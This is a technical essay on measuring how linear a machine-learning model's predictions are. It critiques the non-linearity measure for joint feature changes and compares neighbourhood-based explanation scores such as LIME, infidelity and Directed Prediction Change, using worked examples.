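Here g is the surrogate, and E and Var denote the mean and variance over the data. Unlike the secant in the NLM, g is the best-fitting linear function. The exact λ cannot be negative because the candidates for g include a constant, which would score 0. Eshbaugh reports −0.01 for a network trained on a wave-shaped function, which must be due to estimation error.

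On Eshbaugh's medical insurance cost data, the linear surrogate reproduced the network closely, with a λ of 0.92. But it predicted the actual costs less well than an ordinary linear regression that had never used the network. The surrogate had an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the regression and 0.87 for the network.

This is partly because a small share of a network's variation can contain most of its advantage over a linear regression. The network explains 0.09 more of the variance in costs than the regression does. The 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate misses corresponds to roughly 0.07 of the variance in costs, which is enough to account for most of that difference.

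This does not explain why the surrogate did worse than the linear regression. If the network had learned the true average cost for every combination of features, the best linear approximation of the network would also be the best linear predictor of costs, with an R² of about 0.92 × 0.87, or 0.80. The drop to 0.67 must therefore come from something else, such as systematic errors in the network that the surrogate reproduced, or chance differences between the training and test data.

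Eshbaugh's test on California house prices shows that λ can stay about the same while the surrogate's usefulness changes. Eshbaugh trained a network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. λ was about 0.65 both on similar districts and on the richest 10%, which were not in its training data. The network predicted prices better than its surrogate on the similar districts, but worse on the richest 10%.

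## When several features change together

A patient who ages ten years usually changes in other ways too. If the patient also gains 5 kg, the FME is still the exact difference between two predictions, and the NLM is still a single score. But a high score now supports a much narrower claim, because the NLM considers only "equally proportional changes in all features". Löwe and colleagues list this among the limitations of forward marginal effects.

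Changes are proportional when every feature has completed the same fraction of its step. For this patient, the NLM covers five years with 2.5 kg and eight years with 4 kg. It does not cover ten years with no weight gain, or a gain of 5 kg in the first year. On a chart with age on one axis and weight on the other, the combinations between start and end fill a rectangle, and the NLM covers only the diagonal from start to end. With three features, the path is a straight line between opposite corners of a box.

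If a joint NLM indicates linearity, Scholbeck and colleagues infer that multiplying all the step sizes by the same fraction multiplies the FME by that fraction. For example, if ageing and weight gain together add ten points to the predicted risk and the NLM is 1, half of both changes adds five points. But a doctor can't tell from the NLM how the predicted risk would change if the patient aged and kept a steady weight.

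### How curvature cancels

For a smooth model, the second derivatives of the prediction function f show what the joint NLM leaves out. Let H be the matrix that contains them. Its diagonal entries describe how f bends when one feature changes alone, and its other entries describe how the slope in one feature changes as another feature moves. The curvature along the path is hᵀHh, which for two features is

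hᵀHh = h₁² · f₁₁ + 2h₁h₂ · f₁₂ + h₂² · f₂₂

Here f₁₁ and f₂₂ are the second derivatives for each feature alone, and f₁₂ is the mixed second derivative. For p features, the sum has p(p + 1)/2 terms, or three for two features and 55 for ten. The predictions along the path depend only on the total. If positive and negative terms cancel at every point on the path, the predictions follow the secant exactly, however strongly the function bends in other directions.

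Curvatures cannot cancel where the function bends upwards in every direction or downwards in every direction. Where it bends up in some directions and down in others, like a saddle, some directions always have zero curvature. An analyst who tries many combinations of step sizes is therefore likely to find some along which the function looks straight.

### A saddle, a valley and a product

Three simple functions show how much a joint score can hide. Each step starts at (0, 0) and raises both features by 1.

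| Function | Effect of x₁ alone | Effect of x₂ alone | Joint effect | NLM of x₁ alone | NLM of x₂ alone | Joint NLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle: x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂² | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.90 | −5 | 1 |
| Valley: x₁ + x₂ + 3(x₁ − x₂)² | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Product: x₁ · x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Undefined | Undefined | 0.625 |

On the saddle, both features have the same value t at every point on the path, so the squares cancel and the prediction is 2t, a straight line. The two features do not interact. The score is perfect because one feature's effect bends upwards and the other's bends downwards by the same amount. When x₂ changes alone, the prediction rises to 0.25 and returns to zero, which gives the lowest NLM a parabola can have.

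The path follows the valley floor along the diagonal, where the squared term is zero, so the prediction is again 2t. If only x₁ changes, the prediction climbs the side of the valley and ends at 4, twice the joint effect. Here an interaction causes the cancellation. The curvature terms for the two features are 6 each, and the term that combines them is −12.

The product is the opposite case. For any fixed x₂, its predictions are a straight line in x₁, and vice versa, so neither feature has any curvature of its own. Along the diagonal the prediction is t², for which the quadratic formula gives an NLM of 0.625. The interaction causes the whole shortfall from 1. A joint NLM can therefore be low when no single feature has a curved effect, and high when some do.

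In one simulation by Scholbeck and colleagues, the function is x₁ · x₂ for x₁ below zero, and they raise x₁ by 2 and x₂ by 3. They report that the NLM indicates linearity for many observations. The score varies greatly with the starting point because the net change varies while the curvature stays constant. From (−3, −5), the FME is −13 and the NLM is 0.92. From (−3, 1), the FME is −1 and the NLM is −3.24. At both points, the prediction follows a straight line if only one of the features changes.

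### High joint scores without cancellation

A large linear effect can also hide a small curved one. For example, ageing ten years might add one point to a patient's risk along a parabola with a curvature coefficient c of 2, so that the first five years add nothing. The NLM for age alone is then −0.26. If the weight gain adds nine points along a straight line and the features do not interact, the joint FME is ten points. The curvature coefficient is still 2, but the NLM rises to 0.98 because the deviation from a straight line is now small compared with the total change.

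Tree models have no useful second derivatives, but their jumps can combine in a similar way. Suppose the predicted risk jumps once for age, a quarter of the way through the step, and once by the same amount for weight, three quarters of the way through. Each change alone has an NLM of 0.22. Along the joint path, the two jumps form a regular staircase with an NLM of 0.83. A path usually crosses more splits when more features change, so a joint step in a forest can score higher than any of the separate steps for that reason alone.

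Changing several features together can also enlarge the local linear trust region, the set of step sizes whose NLM meets a threshold. On the saddle, starting from (0, 0), a step in x₂ alone has an NLM of at least 0.9 only up to a size of about 0.34. If x₁ rises by 1 at the same time, every step in x₂ up to about 1.34 meets this threshold. An analyst who saw only the joint region would conclude that the model is close to linear over a change in x₂ about four times as large as the one that meets the threshold when x₂ changes alone.

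### Splitting the joint effect

Predictions at the other corners of the box show how much of a joint effect comes from each feature. For two features, the box has four corners: the start, the end, and the two points where only one feature has changed. If FME₁ and FME₂ are the separate effects from the start, then

joint FME = FME₁ + FME₂ + M

M = f(x₁ + h₁, x₂ + h₂) − f(x₁ + h₁, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂ + h₂) + f(x₁, x₂)

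M is the mixed difference, which Marichal and Mathonet (2009), in *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube*, interpret as the marginal interaction between the features for the given increases. For example, ageing alone might raise a patient's risk from 20% to 25%, the weight gain alone to 23%, and both together to 30%. The joint effect of ten percentage points then consists of five for age, three for weight and a mixed difference of two. The weight gain therefore adds three points at age 50 but five at age 60.

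The mixed difference is 0 for the saddle, −6 for the valley and 1 for the product, so it differs between the two functions that have a joint NLM of 1. On the valley, the separate effects of 4 and 4 add up to 8, which is four times the joint effect. Adding the mixed difference of −6 to this sum gives the joint effect of 2.

A negative mixed difference means that the joint effect is lower than the sum of the separate effects, not that the features lower the prediction. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) describe a text sentiment model in which the words "bad" and "awful" had a positive mixed difference, although together they made the predicted sentiment more negative. They recommend using mixed differences to detect interactions, and measuring a group's effect by switching the whole group from a neutral baseline to its observed values. This group effect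 is a joint FME that starts from the baseline.

Scholbeck and colleagues split the joint FME differently in an appendix to their 2022 preprint. They write the prediction function as a sum of terms for single features, pairs and larger groups, and prove that the joint FME is the sum of the changes in all terms that involve a changed feature. The split depends on how one writes the function. If x₁ · x₂ goes from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the FME is 3, and their formula assigns all of it to the pair if the function is written as a single product term. The corner predictions instead give 1 for each feature and 1 for the interaction. They are more practical because an analyst can compute them for any model without choosing a decomposition.

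As with the NLM, the result depends on the scale of the prediction. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk, and ageing and weight gain each double the odds and together quadruple them. Each change alone raises the risk to 33.3%, and both together raise it to 50%. The mixed difference is 3.3 percentage points when measured in risk, but zero in log-odds. The method in Iwasawa and Matsumori's *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* (2024) works on either scale, because it can also be applied to a transformed prediction.

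### What a zero mixed difference shows

Tsang and colleagues describe the mixed difference geometrically. If it is zero, a plane passes through the predictions at all four corners. The function can still take any values between the corners, as the saddle shows. Iwasawa and Matsumori use a stronger condition, that the mixed difference is zero for every pair of starting and final values. The function is then a sum of parts that each omit at least one of the two features, so the features do not interact anywhere.

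A single zero is much weaker evidence. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + sin(πx₁) · sin(πx₂)

on the same unit square. The sine term is zero on all four edges. The separate NLMs are therefore 1 and the mixed difference is 0, yet the prediction in the centre is 2 instead of 1. Here the joint NLM is the check that finds the problem, with a score of 0.18. If someone multiplies the sine term by (x₁ − x₂), it is zero on the diagonal as well, and none of these checks would detect it.

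### Bicycle rentals

The random forest for bicycle rentals shows why averages are poor evidence about interactions. Raising the temperature by 5 degrees had an average effect of 307 rentals, and lowering humidity by 10 percentage points had an average effect of 108. Making both changes together had an average effect of 414, almost exactly the sum. Löwe and colleagues conclude that, on average, the two changes don't interact.

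The difference between 414 and 415 estimates only the mean of the mixed differences, which can be near zero even if every one of them is large. If drier air added 300 rentals to the effect of warming on half the days and subtracted 300 on the other half, the average separate effects would still add up to the average joint effect. A better summary would be the distribution of the mixed differences, or at least their average absolute value.

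Because of the envelope check, the three averages also cover different days. The humidity average includes 48 of the warmest days, which are missing from the joint average. If lowering humidity added 100 more rentals on those days than on the rest, including them would raise the humidity average by about 7 rentals, more than the gap between 414 and 415. To average the mixed differences correctly, an analyst has to use the same days for all four predictions.

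For the joint change, the average NLM was 0.36, so Löwe and colleagues judged the secant a poor description of the predictions on average. This is compatible with the additive averages because the NLM can be low without any interaction, for instance if the predictions rise with temperature in a few large jumps. The score doesn't show whether temperature, humidity or their combination is responsible, and it may partly reflect the package's default of four sampled points per path.

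Also lowering the wind speed by 5 miles per hour raised the average effect to 538. The extra 124 rentals match the result of scaling up the average effect of wind alone, a loss of 24.7 rentals per additional mile per hour. But the same calculation fails for humidity. Each additional percentage point reduces rentals by 19.9 on average, which suggests a gain of 199 for a ten-point drop, but the actual gain was 108. The agreement for wind is therefore weak evidence that its effect is linear or independent of the other two features.

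The package's online tutorial, fmeffects, has another joint example, a drop of 3 degrees in temperature and 10 percentage points in humidity. The average effect is a loss of 120 rentals, with a standard deviation of 487. A decision tree divided the days into three groups by season and humidity:

| Days | Number of days | Average effect (rentals) |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 188 | +222 |
| Other seasons, higher humidity | 223 | −25 |
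| Other seasons, humidity below about 66% | 315 | −391 |

Cooler, drier air raises predicted rentals in summer and lowers them during the rest of the year. This variation is a good reason not to rely on the average of −120, but it doesn't prove that temperature and humidity interact. Even in a model that adds a curved temperature effect to a separate humidity effect, cooling could raise predicted rentals on hot days and lower them on cold ones. Only predictions with one feature changed at a time can show whether the variation comes from an interaction or from a curved temperature effect.

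### Wines and housing districts

Scholbeck and colleagues also searched for a trust region in two features of the same white wine, pH and alcohol content. They tried combinations of steps in multiples of 20% of each feature's interquartile range and found some with an NLM of at least 0.9. As with alcohol alone, some short steps were almost bound to reach this threshold. Longer steps may reach it because the curvatures in the two features cancel, so the result does not show that the model is close to linear in pH or in alcohol separately.

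Across the whole data set, pH and alcohol showed signs of an interaction. The predicted ratings depended strongly on alcohol at low pH but hardly at all at high pH. Raising the pH by 0.3 and the alcohol by one percentage point mostly improved the predicted ratings of wines with low to medium values of both, but the effect became increasingly negative for wines with high values of both.

They then added a third change, 0.5 grams more potassium sulphate per cubic decimetre. The effects became noticeably larger and formed several clusters, but their average was still negligible. The prediction function was considerably non-linear along most of the joint steps.

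Scholbeck and colleagues got the opposite result in an example in their 2022 preprint. They trained the same type of model on Boston housing districts and lowered three features together: the crime rate by 5, the nitrogen oxides concentration by 0.1 and the number of pupils per teacher by 1. For most districts, predicted home values increased greatly and the NLM was close to 1.

Differences in step size probably explain part of the contrast. The sulphate step spans 58% of the feature's observed range, and the steps in pH and alcohol span 27% and 16% of theirs. In the housing data, the three steps span about 6%, 21% and 11%. The comparison therefore does not show that one model is simpler than the other.

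Scholbeck and colleagues also lowered the crime rate alone, and the effect was approximately linear for every district in the analysis. This makes it unlikely that crime has a strongly curved effect despite the high joint scores. The joint scores alone don't show whether nitrogen oxides or class size has such an effect.

### Checking more of the box

The simplest addition to a joint NLM is a separate NLM for each feature, computed along the edges that leave the starting point. These separate scores reveal the saddle, where x₂ scores −5. They are less informative for the product, because both edges from the start are flat and their scores are undefined. The other two edges, which lead to the end point, have an NLM of 1. Scoring all four edges shows whether a feature's effect changes shape after the other feature has moved.

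Adding the mixed difference costs nothing once the edges are available, since they include all four corners. The separate effects and the mixed difference also provide a reference surface for unequal fractions. If t₁ and t₂ are the fractions of the two steps completed, the surface is

f(x) + t₁ · FME₁ + t₂ · FME₂ + t₁t₂ · M

The surface built from the four corner predictions matches the model at every corner. The joint FME alone can't serve as this kind of reference because it doesn't show how much of the effect belongs to each feature. For the product, the surface is exact everywhere, so the four corner predictions fully describe the function even though its joint NLM is only 0.625. For the valley, the surface is inaccurate. With t₁ at one quarter and t₂ at three quarters, it gives 2.88, while the function gives 1.75. Comparing the surface with the model at a few points like this, away from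 both the edges and the diagonal, is a test that takes little computation.

If an analyst knows the order in which features usually change, the path can follow that order. On the valley, raising x₁ first and then x₂ takes the prediction up to 4 and back down to 2. With equal time for each change, the NLM of this route is −0.59, compared with 1 on the diagonal, although both routes have the same start, end and FME. On a route with bends, the length factor in the NLM's integrals no longer cancels, so the score would depend on the features' units, such as kilograms or pounds. Weighting each stretch of the route by the time it takes avoids this.

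Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all possible orders, are less useful for this purpose. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) study a version for finite changes and connect it to the decomposition of such a change. In the valley example, x₁ adds 4 if it changes first and −2 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 1, and the same holds for x₂. The two values sum to the joint effect of 2, but neither is close to the change of 4 that the model predicts when one feature changes alone.

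### An R² for the whole box

A more thorough check compares the prediction function with a plane over the entire box. Marichal and Mathonet use least squares to define the best approximation of a function on a unit cube, and give an R² for its fit. Their measure can be applied to a step once each feature is rescaled so that 0 is its starting value and 1 is its final value. Every combination of feature values in the box counts equally, as it can in methods that sample a neighbourhood.

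The analyst has to decide which plane to test. One option is to keep the joint FME and divide it equally between the features. For the saddle, this gives the plane x₁ + x₂. Its mean squared error over the box is 16/90 and the variance of the function is 31/90, so R² is 1 − 16/31, or 15/31. The best-fitting plane, 2x₁, has a mean squared error of 1/90 and an R² of 30/31.

| Function | Joint NLM | R² with the effect split equally | R² of the best plane | R² of the best plane plus a product term |
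|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle | 1 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Valley | 1 | −0.16 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.625 | −0.43 | 0.86 | 1 |

For the saddle, the 0.97 means that a plane describes the function well over the box, and the 0.48 means that the equal split gives the wrong plane. The separate effects of 2 and 0 give the right plane, which cannot be determined from the joint FME of 2. The saddle has a high R² even though the NLM for one feature is −5, because the deviation in x₂ is small compared with the total variation in the box.

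For the valley, even the best plane explains only a third of the variation, so the box-wide score is low even though the joint NLM is perfect. The last column of the table gives the score when the fit also includes a term in x₁ · x₂. Adding this term raises the valley's score from 0.32 to 0.81, so this simple form of interaction explains 0.49 of the variation. The remaining 0.19 comes from the curvature of each feature. For the product, the interaction term explains everything the plane leaves out.

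### The growing number of corners

These checks take few model evaluations for two features but can take very many for ten. A full split of a joint effect requires the prediction at every corner of the box. Borgonovo (2017), in *Estimation and a Computational Shortcut*, puts the number of evaluations for n features at 2ⁿ − 1, which is also the number of separate and interaction effects. Three features require seven evaluations in addition to the one at the starting point, and ten require 1,023. The table counts the distinct points at which the model must predict, with 13 points for each path or edge.

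| Check | Two features | Ten features | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint NLM | 13 | 13 | Anything away from the proportional path |
| Separate NLMs from the start | 25 | 121 | Interactions |
| Separate effects and mixed differences of pairs | 4 | 56 | Curvature between corners, larger interactions |
| All corners | 4 | 1,024 | Curvature between corners |
| R² from 1,000 random points | 1,000 | 1,000 | Narrow features |
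| R² from a grid with 11 values per feature | 121 | About 26 billion | Features narrower than the grid |

Limiting the analysis to pairs is often a reasonable compromise. *Approximating Functions on Boxes* (2018) has a theorem supporting this for simple functions. If the function is a polynomial of degree k, its values at the corners with at most k changed features determine its values at all the others. For a quadratic function of ten features, the values at 56 corners are therefore enough to work out all 1,024.

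A trained model is rarely an exact quadratic, so the separate effects and the mixed differences of pairs may not add up to the joint FME. Subtracting them all from the joint FME leaves the total contribution of interactions between three or more features. This check needs no new prediction at the end point, because the joint FME already includes it. With three features, the remainder is exactly the three-way interaction. With more, a small remainder suggests that the higher-order interactions are small but doesn't prove it, because larger ones can cancel.

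A pair's mixed difference can also depend on the values of the other features. With ten features, the other eight have 256 possible combinations of old and new values. Tsang and colleagues use only two of these, one with all the other features at the baseline and one with all of them at the values of the case in question. For a step, the start and end values can be used instead. The number of predictions then grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially. This assumes that mixtures of old and new values create no important interactions of their own, which is plausible for words in a sentence with a blank baseline but less so for a patient's measurements.

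*Interactions and computer experiments* concludes that no single method can always identify the true source of an interaction, and recommends combining methods that work at different scales. For a joint step, a sensible order is to compute the joint NLM, then the separate NLMs and the mixed differences. If these results conflict, or if the decision depends on changes that are not proportional, the next step is to estimate the box-wide R².

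### Corners where nobody lives

Extra predictions are useful only if the training data supports them. Suppose a child ages from 5 to 10 and grows from 110 to 138 cm. The start, the end and most points on the straight path between them are ordinary. But the mixed difference also uses predictions at the other two corners of the box, a five-year-old who is 138 cm tall and a ten-year-old who is 110 cm tall. The training data may contain no such children, in which case both of those predictions are extrapolations.

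The envelope check cannot detect this, because each corner only combines values from the start and the end. Under a stricter definition, which Scholbeck and colleagues take from King and Zeng, a point is an extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every observation. Linear programming can test this efficiently. If the start and end are both inside the hull, so is the whole proportional path, but a corner can be outside. The hull can still contain large empty areas, especially with many correlated features, so a point inside it may have no similar observations nearby.

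Another measure, for random forests, counts how often the trees put two cases in the same final group. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest using it to compare new points with the training data. Predictions at a corner that rarely shares a group with any training case deserve little trust.

The same concern applies to a box-wide R², which gives as much weight to a very tall five-year-old as to a typical seven-year-old. An analyst can leave out implausible points or give them less weight, but the result then depends on the data as well as on the model and the step. When features are as closely linked as a child's age and height, the proportional path may be the only part of the box that the data support well. A joint NLM is then reasonable, as long as the analyst doesn't use it to claim what the model would predict for a child who gets older without growing.

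## Scoring an explanation over a neighbourhood instead of a path

The NLM depends only on predictions along one path. Many other scores use points scattered around a case, often in directions unrelated to the change someone is considering. For the 50-year-old patient, a neighbourhood might cover ages from 40 to 60 and weights within 5 kg of the current one, although the step only increases age and weight.

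The saddle from the previous section, x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂², shows how these scores differ. Its joint NLM from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 1, although the function bends upwards in x₁ and downwards in x₂. The examples below use a square neighbourhood of half-width w centred on (0, 0), so both features range from −w to w.

### How well a surrogate fits

Most of these scores go back to LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME draws random points, obtains the model's prediction at each, and fits a linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to points near the case. The fitted model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the original, and its coefficients are the explanation. A setting called the kernel width controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.

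Researchers score a surrogate by comparing it with the model at sampled points. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives the surrogate's typical error in the units of the prediction. R² compares the squared error with the variation in the model's predictions over the sample, as the NLM does along a path and the linearity score λ(f) does over a data set. Unlike the NLM's line, which must pass through the predictions at both ends of the step, a surrogate can miss the prediction for the case it explains.

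On the saddle, the best-fitting plane is x₁ + x₂ for a square of any size. Its scores still depend heavily on the square:

| Half-width w | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.69 |

An R² is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports the region. Even a fairly high value doesn't guarantee that each coefficient describes its feature's effect well. On the plane, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the prediction, but on the saddle the prediction returns to its starting value.

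In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) changed both LIME's sampling and its surrogate. Their method, HF-LIME, draws points directly from a ball around the case, whereas LIME draws them widely and gives the distant ones little weight. Its surrogate is made of straight pieces joined at bends, fitted with multivariate adaptive regression splines. They tested it on five data sets with three types of classifier and six kernel widths, and computed each RMSE from 50,000 points. On average, the RMSE was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that also samples from a ball but fits a linear surrogate.

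Shrestha and colleagues write that HF-LIME consistently had the lowest error, but their results include exceptions. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, for instance, LEMON had an RMSE of 0.228 at LIME's default kernel width, compared with 0.287 for HF-LIME.

A low RMSE for HF-LIME alone is no evidence that the model is locally linear, because HF-LIME's surrogate can be nonlinear and follow a curve. Comparing its RMSE with LEMON's is more useful, since the main difference between the two methods is that LEMON's surrogate is linear. On credit data with a naive Bayes classifier and a kernel width of 0.5, the RMSE was 0.277 for LEMON and 0.118 for HF-LIME, so the linear surrogate must have missed a lot of the model's shape.

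The kernel width also had a large effect. LIME's default width is 0.75 · √n for n features, which Shrestha and colleagues consider too wide to be local. At this width, LIME's average RMSE for the neural network on the breast cancer data was 0.985. Predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a constant equal to the mean prediction would have an RMSE of at most 0.5.

But a wider region can also lower the RMSE. On liver patient data with a naive Bayes classifier, LEMON's RMSE fell from 0.295 at a width of 0.3 to 0.003 at a width of 4, probably because the predictions hardly vary over most of the wider region and are therefore easy to match. R² would correct for this because it divides the error by that variation.

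### A surrogate for the decision boundary

A neighbourhood can also be centred somewhere other than the case. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that an explanation of a classification should describe the nearby decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. If a case is far from the boundary, all the points around it may belong to one class, and a surrogate can classify them all correctly even if it places the boundary in the wrong direction.

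ABLE starts from random points near the case. For each one, it searches for a small change that switches the predicted class, then for another small change that switches it back. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to all these pairs.

Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE on 18 neural networks, three for each of six data sets. The best version had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. At least one version of ABLE scored higher than all four competing methods on 16 of the 18 networks, and the version with the best average did so on 15.

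These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the experiment scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's points lay within 0.2 of the case, on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If LIME used its default kernel width, its neighbourhood was far wider, and a wider neighbourhood is usually harder to fit. The size of this effect is uncertain. In a test of ABLE's settings, widening its radius from 0.2 to 1 reduced its R² only from 0.908 to 0.890, but LIME's default width for the 30 features of the breast cancer data is 4.1.

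ABLE's R² also contains almost no information about predictions closer than 0.2 to the case, because of how ABLE draws its test points. It generates Gaussian noise and shortens any noise vector longer than the radius of 0.2 to that length. With more than a few features, almost every vector is longer than the radius, so nearly all the points end up exactly 0.2 from the case.

ABLE's surrogate is an S-shaped curve, so a high R² also doesn't mean that probabilities change in proportion to the features. The logistic model from the first section could get a perfect R², even though its NLM for a step from X = −5 to X = 0 is 0.67.

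### Is an artificial sample a fair test?

Scholbeck and colleagues object to judging explanations by how well a surrogate fits. The surrogate is fitted to an artificial sample that the analyst is unsure how to draw, and they doubt that a good fit to such a sample measures faithfulness to the model.

The objection combines two kinds of uncertainty. One is random error, which an analyst can measure and reduce. Once the analyst states how the points are drawn, the RMSE over that distribution is a fixed number that a sample can estimate. On the saddle with w = 1, a sample of 1,000 points estimates the plane's RMSE of 0.42 with a standard error of about 0.008.

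Guarantees also exist for surrogates scored on the same sample they were fitted to. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) prove one for linear explanations of models with yes-or-no features. With 100 features and five coefficients, 2.9 million samples are enough to be 95% confident that the error over the whole neighbourhood exceeds the error on the sample by at most 0.1. This worst-case figure is very pessimistic. In their experiments with 5,000 samples, the average difference between the two errors was at most 0.005 on each of 16 data sets.

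The other uncertainty is which neighbourhood to use, and more samples cannot resolve it. The saddle's R² is 0.94, 0.79 or 0.48 depending on the square, and all three values are correct. The NLM also depends on the step size, but an analyst who reports the effect of ten more years has already chosen it. The objection is therefore strongest when an analyst uses a default neighbourhood that was not chosen for the question at hand.

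### Infidelity

Some scores judge an explanation without fitting a new surrogate. They start from an attribution, a list with one number per feature, and test how well it predicts the model's response to changes. Yeh and colleagues proposed the best-known score of this type, infidelity, in 2019. If a is the attribution and δ a random change in the features, infidelity is the mean of

[a · δ − (f(x + δ) − f(x))]²

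The first term is the change in prediction that the attribution implies, and the second is the actual change in the model's prediction. A value of 0 means they match perfectly.

The saddle's slopes at (0, 0) are 1 and 1. Using them as the attribution leaves an error of δ₁² − δ₂². If δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 in each feature, the infidelity is 0.0064. Its square root, 0.08, is the typical error, while the prediction typically changes by 0.29.

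Infidelity isn't normalised, so converting probabilities to percentages multiplies it by 10,000. Dividing it by the mean squared change in prediction would make it independent of the units, and gives 0.07 for the saddle. Unlike the R² of a surrogate, infidelity measures every change from the model's actual prediction for the case, so shifting an explanation's plane up or down can't improve its score.

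Infidelity takes a lot of computation to estimate because of the random noise. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, computed it for explanations of a neural network that classifies images of skin lesions. Small samples left too much uncertainty to tell the explanation methods apart reliably, so they used 640 random changes for each explanation.

### Directed Prediction Change

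Iselborn and colleagues propose Directed Prediction Change (DPC), a score that involves no random sampling. DPC replaces features with their average values one at a time, in the order of their attributions, and records how the prediction changes each time. It then repeats the process in reverse order. The score is the area between the two curves, with more weight on the early changes.

An older version of this test gives an attribution a higher score if the prediction falls when an important feature is replaced. That is a mistake if the replacement raises the feature's value. For example, if a patient is younger than average and predicted risk increases with age, replacing the patient's age with the average should raise the predicted risk, so a rise is evidence that a positive attribution for age is correct. DPC accounts for this by multiplying each change in prediction by the signs of the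 attribution and the change in the feature.

A linear model is a good test because its slopes are the correct local explanation. The slopes scored about the same as random numbers on the older score, but clearly above the other methods on DPC. DPC requires 40 model evaluations per explanation and was on average about eight times as fast as infidelity for the skin images. It was less reliable for images than for tabular data, perhaps because each replacement changes many pixels whose attributions can conflict.

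Iselborn and colleagues argue that DPC and infidelity measure the same property, but the evidence is mixed. Low infidelity and high DPC are both good, so the two scores should be negatively correlated. Across several explanation methods, the rank correlations for four models ranged from −0.42 to −0.71. Across different settings of LIME, they were −0.83, −0.64, −0.07 and +0.70. For the neural network with the +0.70 correlation, settings that did well on one score tended to do badly on the other.

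They attribute this partly to almost identical infidelity values, and partly to settings where LIME gave every feature an attribution near zero. Infidelity rated these settings worst, whereas DPC rated some others lower. They prefer DPC's ranking because users can easily recognise an empty explanation. However, attributions of zero imply that the prediction never changes, so an explanation with lower infidelity predicts the response to small changes better than an empty one does, unless the difference is sampling error. The scores may disagree because DPC moves each feature all the way to its average, which can be a large change.

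DPC also can't detect non-linearity in the sense used here, because it uses only the order and signs of the attributions. Multiplying them all by 100 leaves DPC unchanged. An attribution could get the best possible DPC and still not show whether five years have half the effect of ten.

### The superposition test

For a linear function, the prediction at a weighted average of several points equals the weighted average of their predictions, provided the weights add up to 1. Alibi, a software library from the company Seldon, measures how far a model departs from this rule. Seldon's *LinearityMeasure*, the documentation page for the test, defines the score as

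L = | Σ αᵢ f(vᵢ) − f(Σ αᵢ vᵢ) |

where the vᵢ are points near the case and the αᵢ are their weights. A score of 0 means that the rule holds for these points. The user can take the points from a regular grid around the case or use its nearest neighbours in the training data. The neighbours are real cases, which reduces the risk of extrapolation, although an average of real cases need not itself resemble one.

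The global version takes one average over all the points. Over any square centred on (0, 0), it gives the saddle a score of 0, because the upward bend in x₁ and the downward bend in x₂ cancel. The saddle's joint NLM is perfect for the same reason, so looking in every direction does not help here.

The pairwise version compares the case with one neighbour at a time and averages the absolute gaps. With equal weights, each gap is the distance between the curve and the secant halfway along the path to that neighbour. This version is therefore closely related to the NLM, but it uses many paths and checks only one point on each. For the saddle with w = 1, the average gap is 0.083, so the pairwise version detects the bends. It misses curves that cross the secant at the midpoint, such as the S-curve 3t² − 2t³.

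Neither version normalises the result, so a score of 0.083 could be large for one model and negligible for another. For classifiers, Seldon applies the test to the logarithm of each class probability, and warns that the result can differ from one based on the model's internal scores. Even a logistic regression, which is exactly linear in log-odds, has a nonzero score. If its log-odds rise from 0 to 4, the log-probabilities at the two ends average −0.36, but the log-probability at the midpoint is −0.13.

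### Fidelity and relevance

An explanation can be accurate on average over a neighbourhood and still be wrong about the case it is meant to explain. Koriche and colleagues therefore distinguish fidelity from relevance. Their explanations are weighted sums of a few yes-or-no features, and each sum must equal the model's prediction for the case. For example, a loan applicant's predicted interest rate of 8% might be 11 percentage points for a short credit history minus 3 for low debt.

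The fidelity error measures how far the weighted sum is from the model's predictions across the whole neighbourhood. The relevance error measures how far the model's predictions are from its prediction for the applicant, but only at points with the same weighted sum as the applicant, here 8%. Both errors are a quarter of the mean squared difference, with predictions scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

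To generate neighbours, they change each feature independently with a probability that depends on a setting σ. Larger values of σ keep the neighbours more similar to the case. If the explanation uses at most k features, then

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k · fidelity error

At σ = 1, each feature keeps its value with a probability of 0.73, so all five features of an explanation stay the same with a probability of about 0.21. At those points, the weighted sum equals the prediction for the original case, so they count towards both errors. Points with this sum therefore make up at least 21% of the neighbourhood, and the relevance error is at most 1/0.21, or 4.8, times the fidelity error. At σ = 3, the factor is only 1.3.

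The relevance error does not bound the fidelity error in the same way. An explanation that fails only at points with a different weighted sum can have a small relevance error and a large fidelity error.

Koriche and colleagues compared their exact method with LIME on neural networks trained on 16 data sets. LIME had a lower fidelity error on 14 of them but a higher relevance error on 15. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, LIME's fidelity error was 0.095, compared with 0.106 for the exact method. LIME's relevance error was 0.137, almost twice the exact method's 0.070.

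LIME can do better on fidelity because its surrogate does not have to match the prediction for the case being explained, and in all 160 tests it did not match. More data did not help LIME. In tests on four data sets with varying sample sizes, the paper's methods had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

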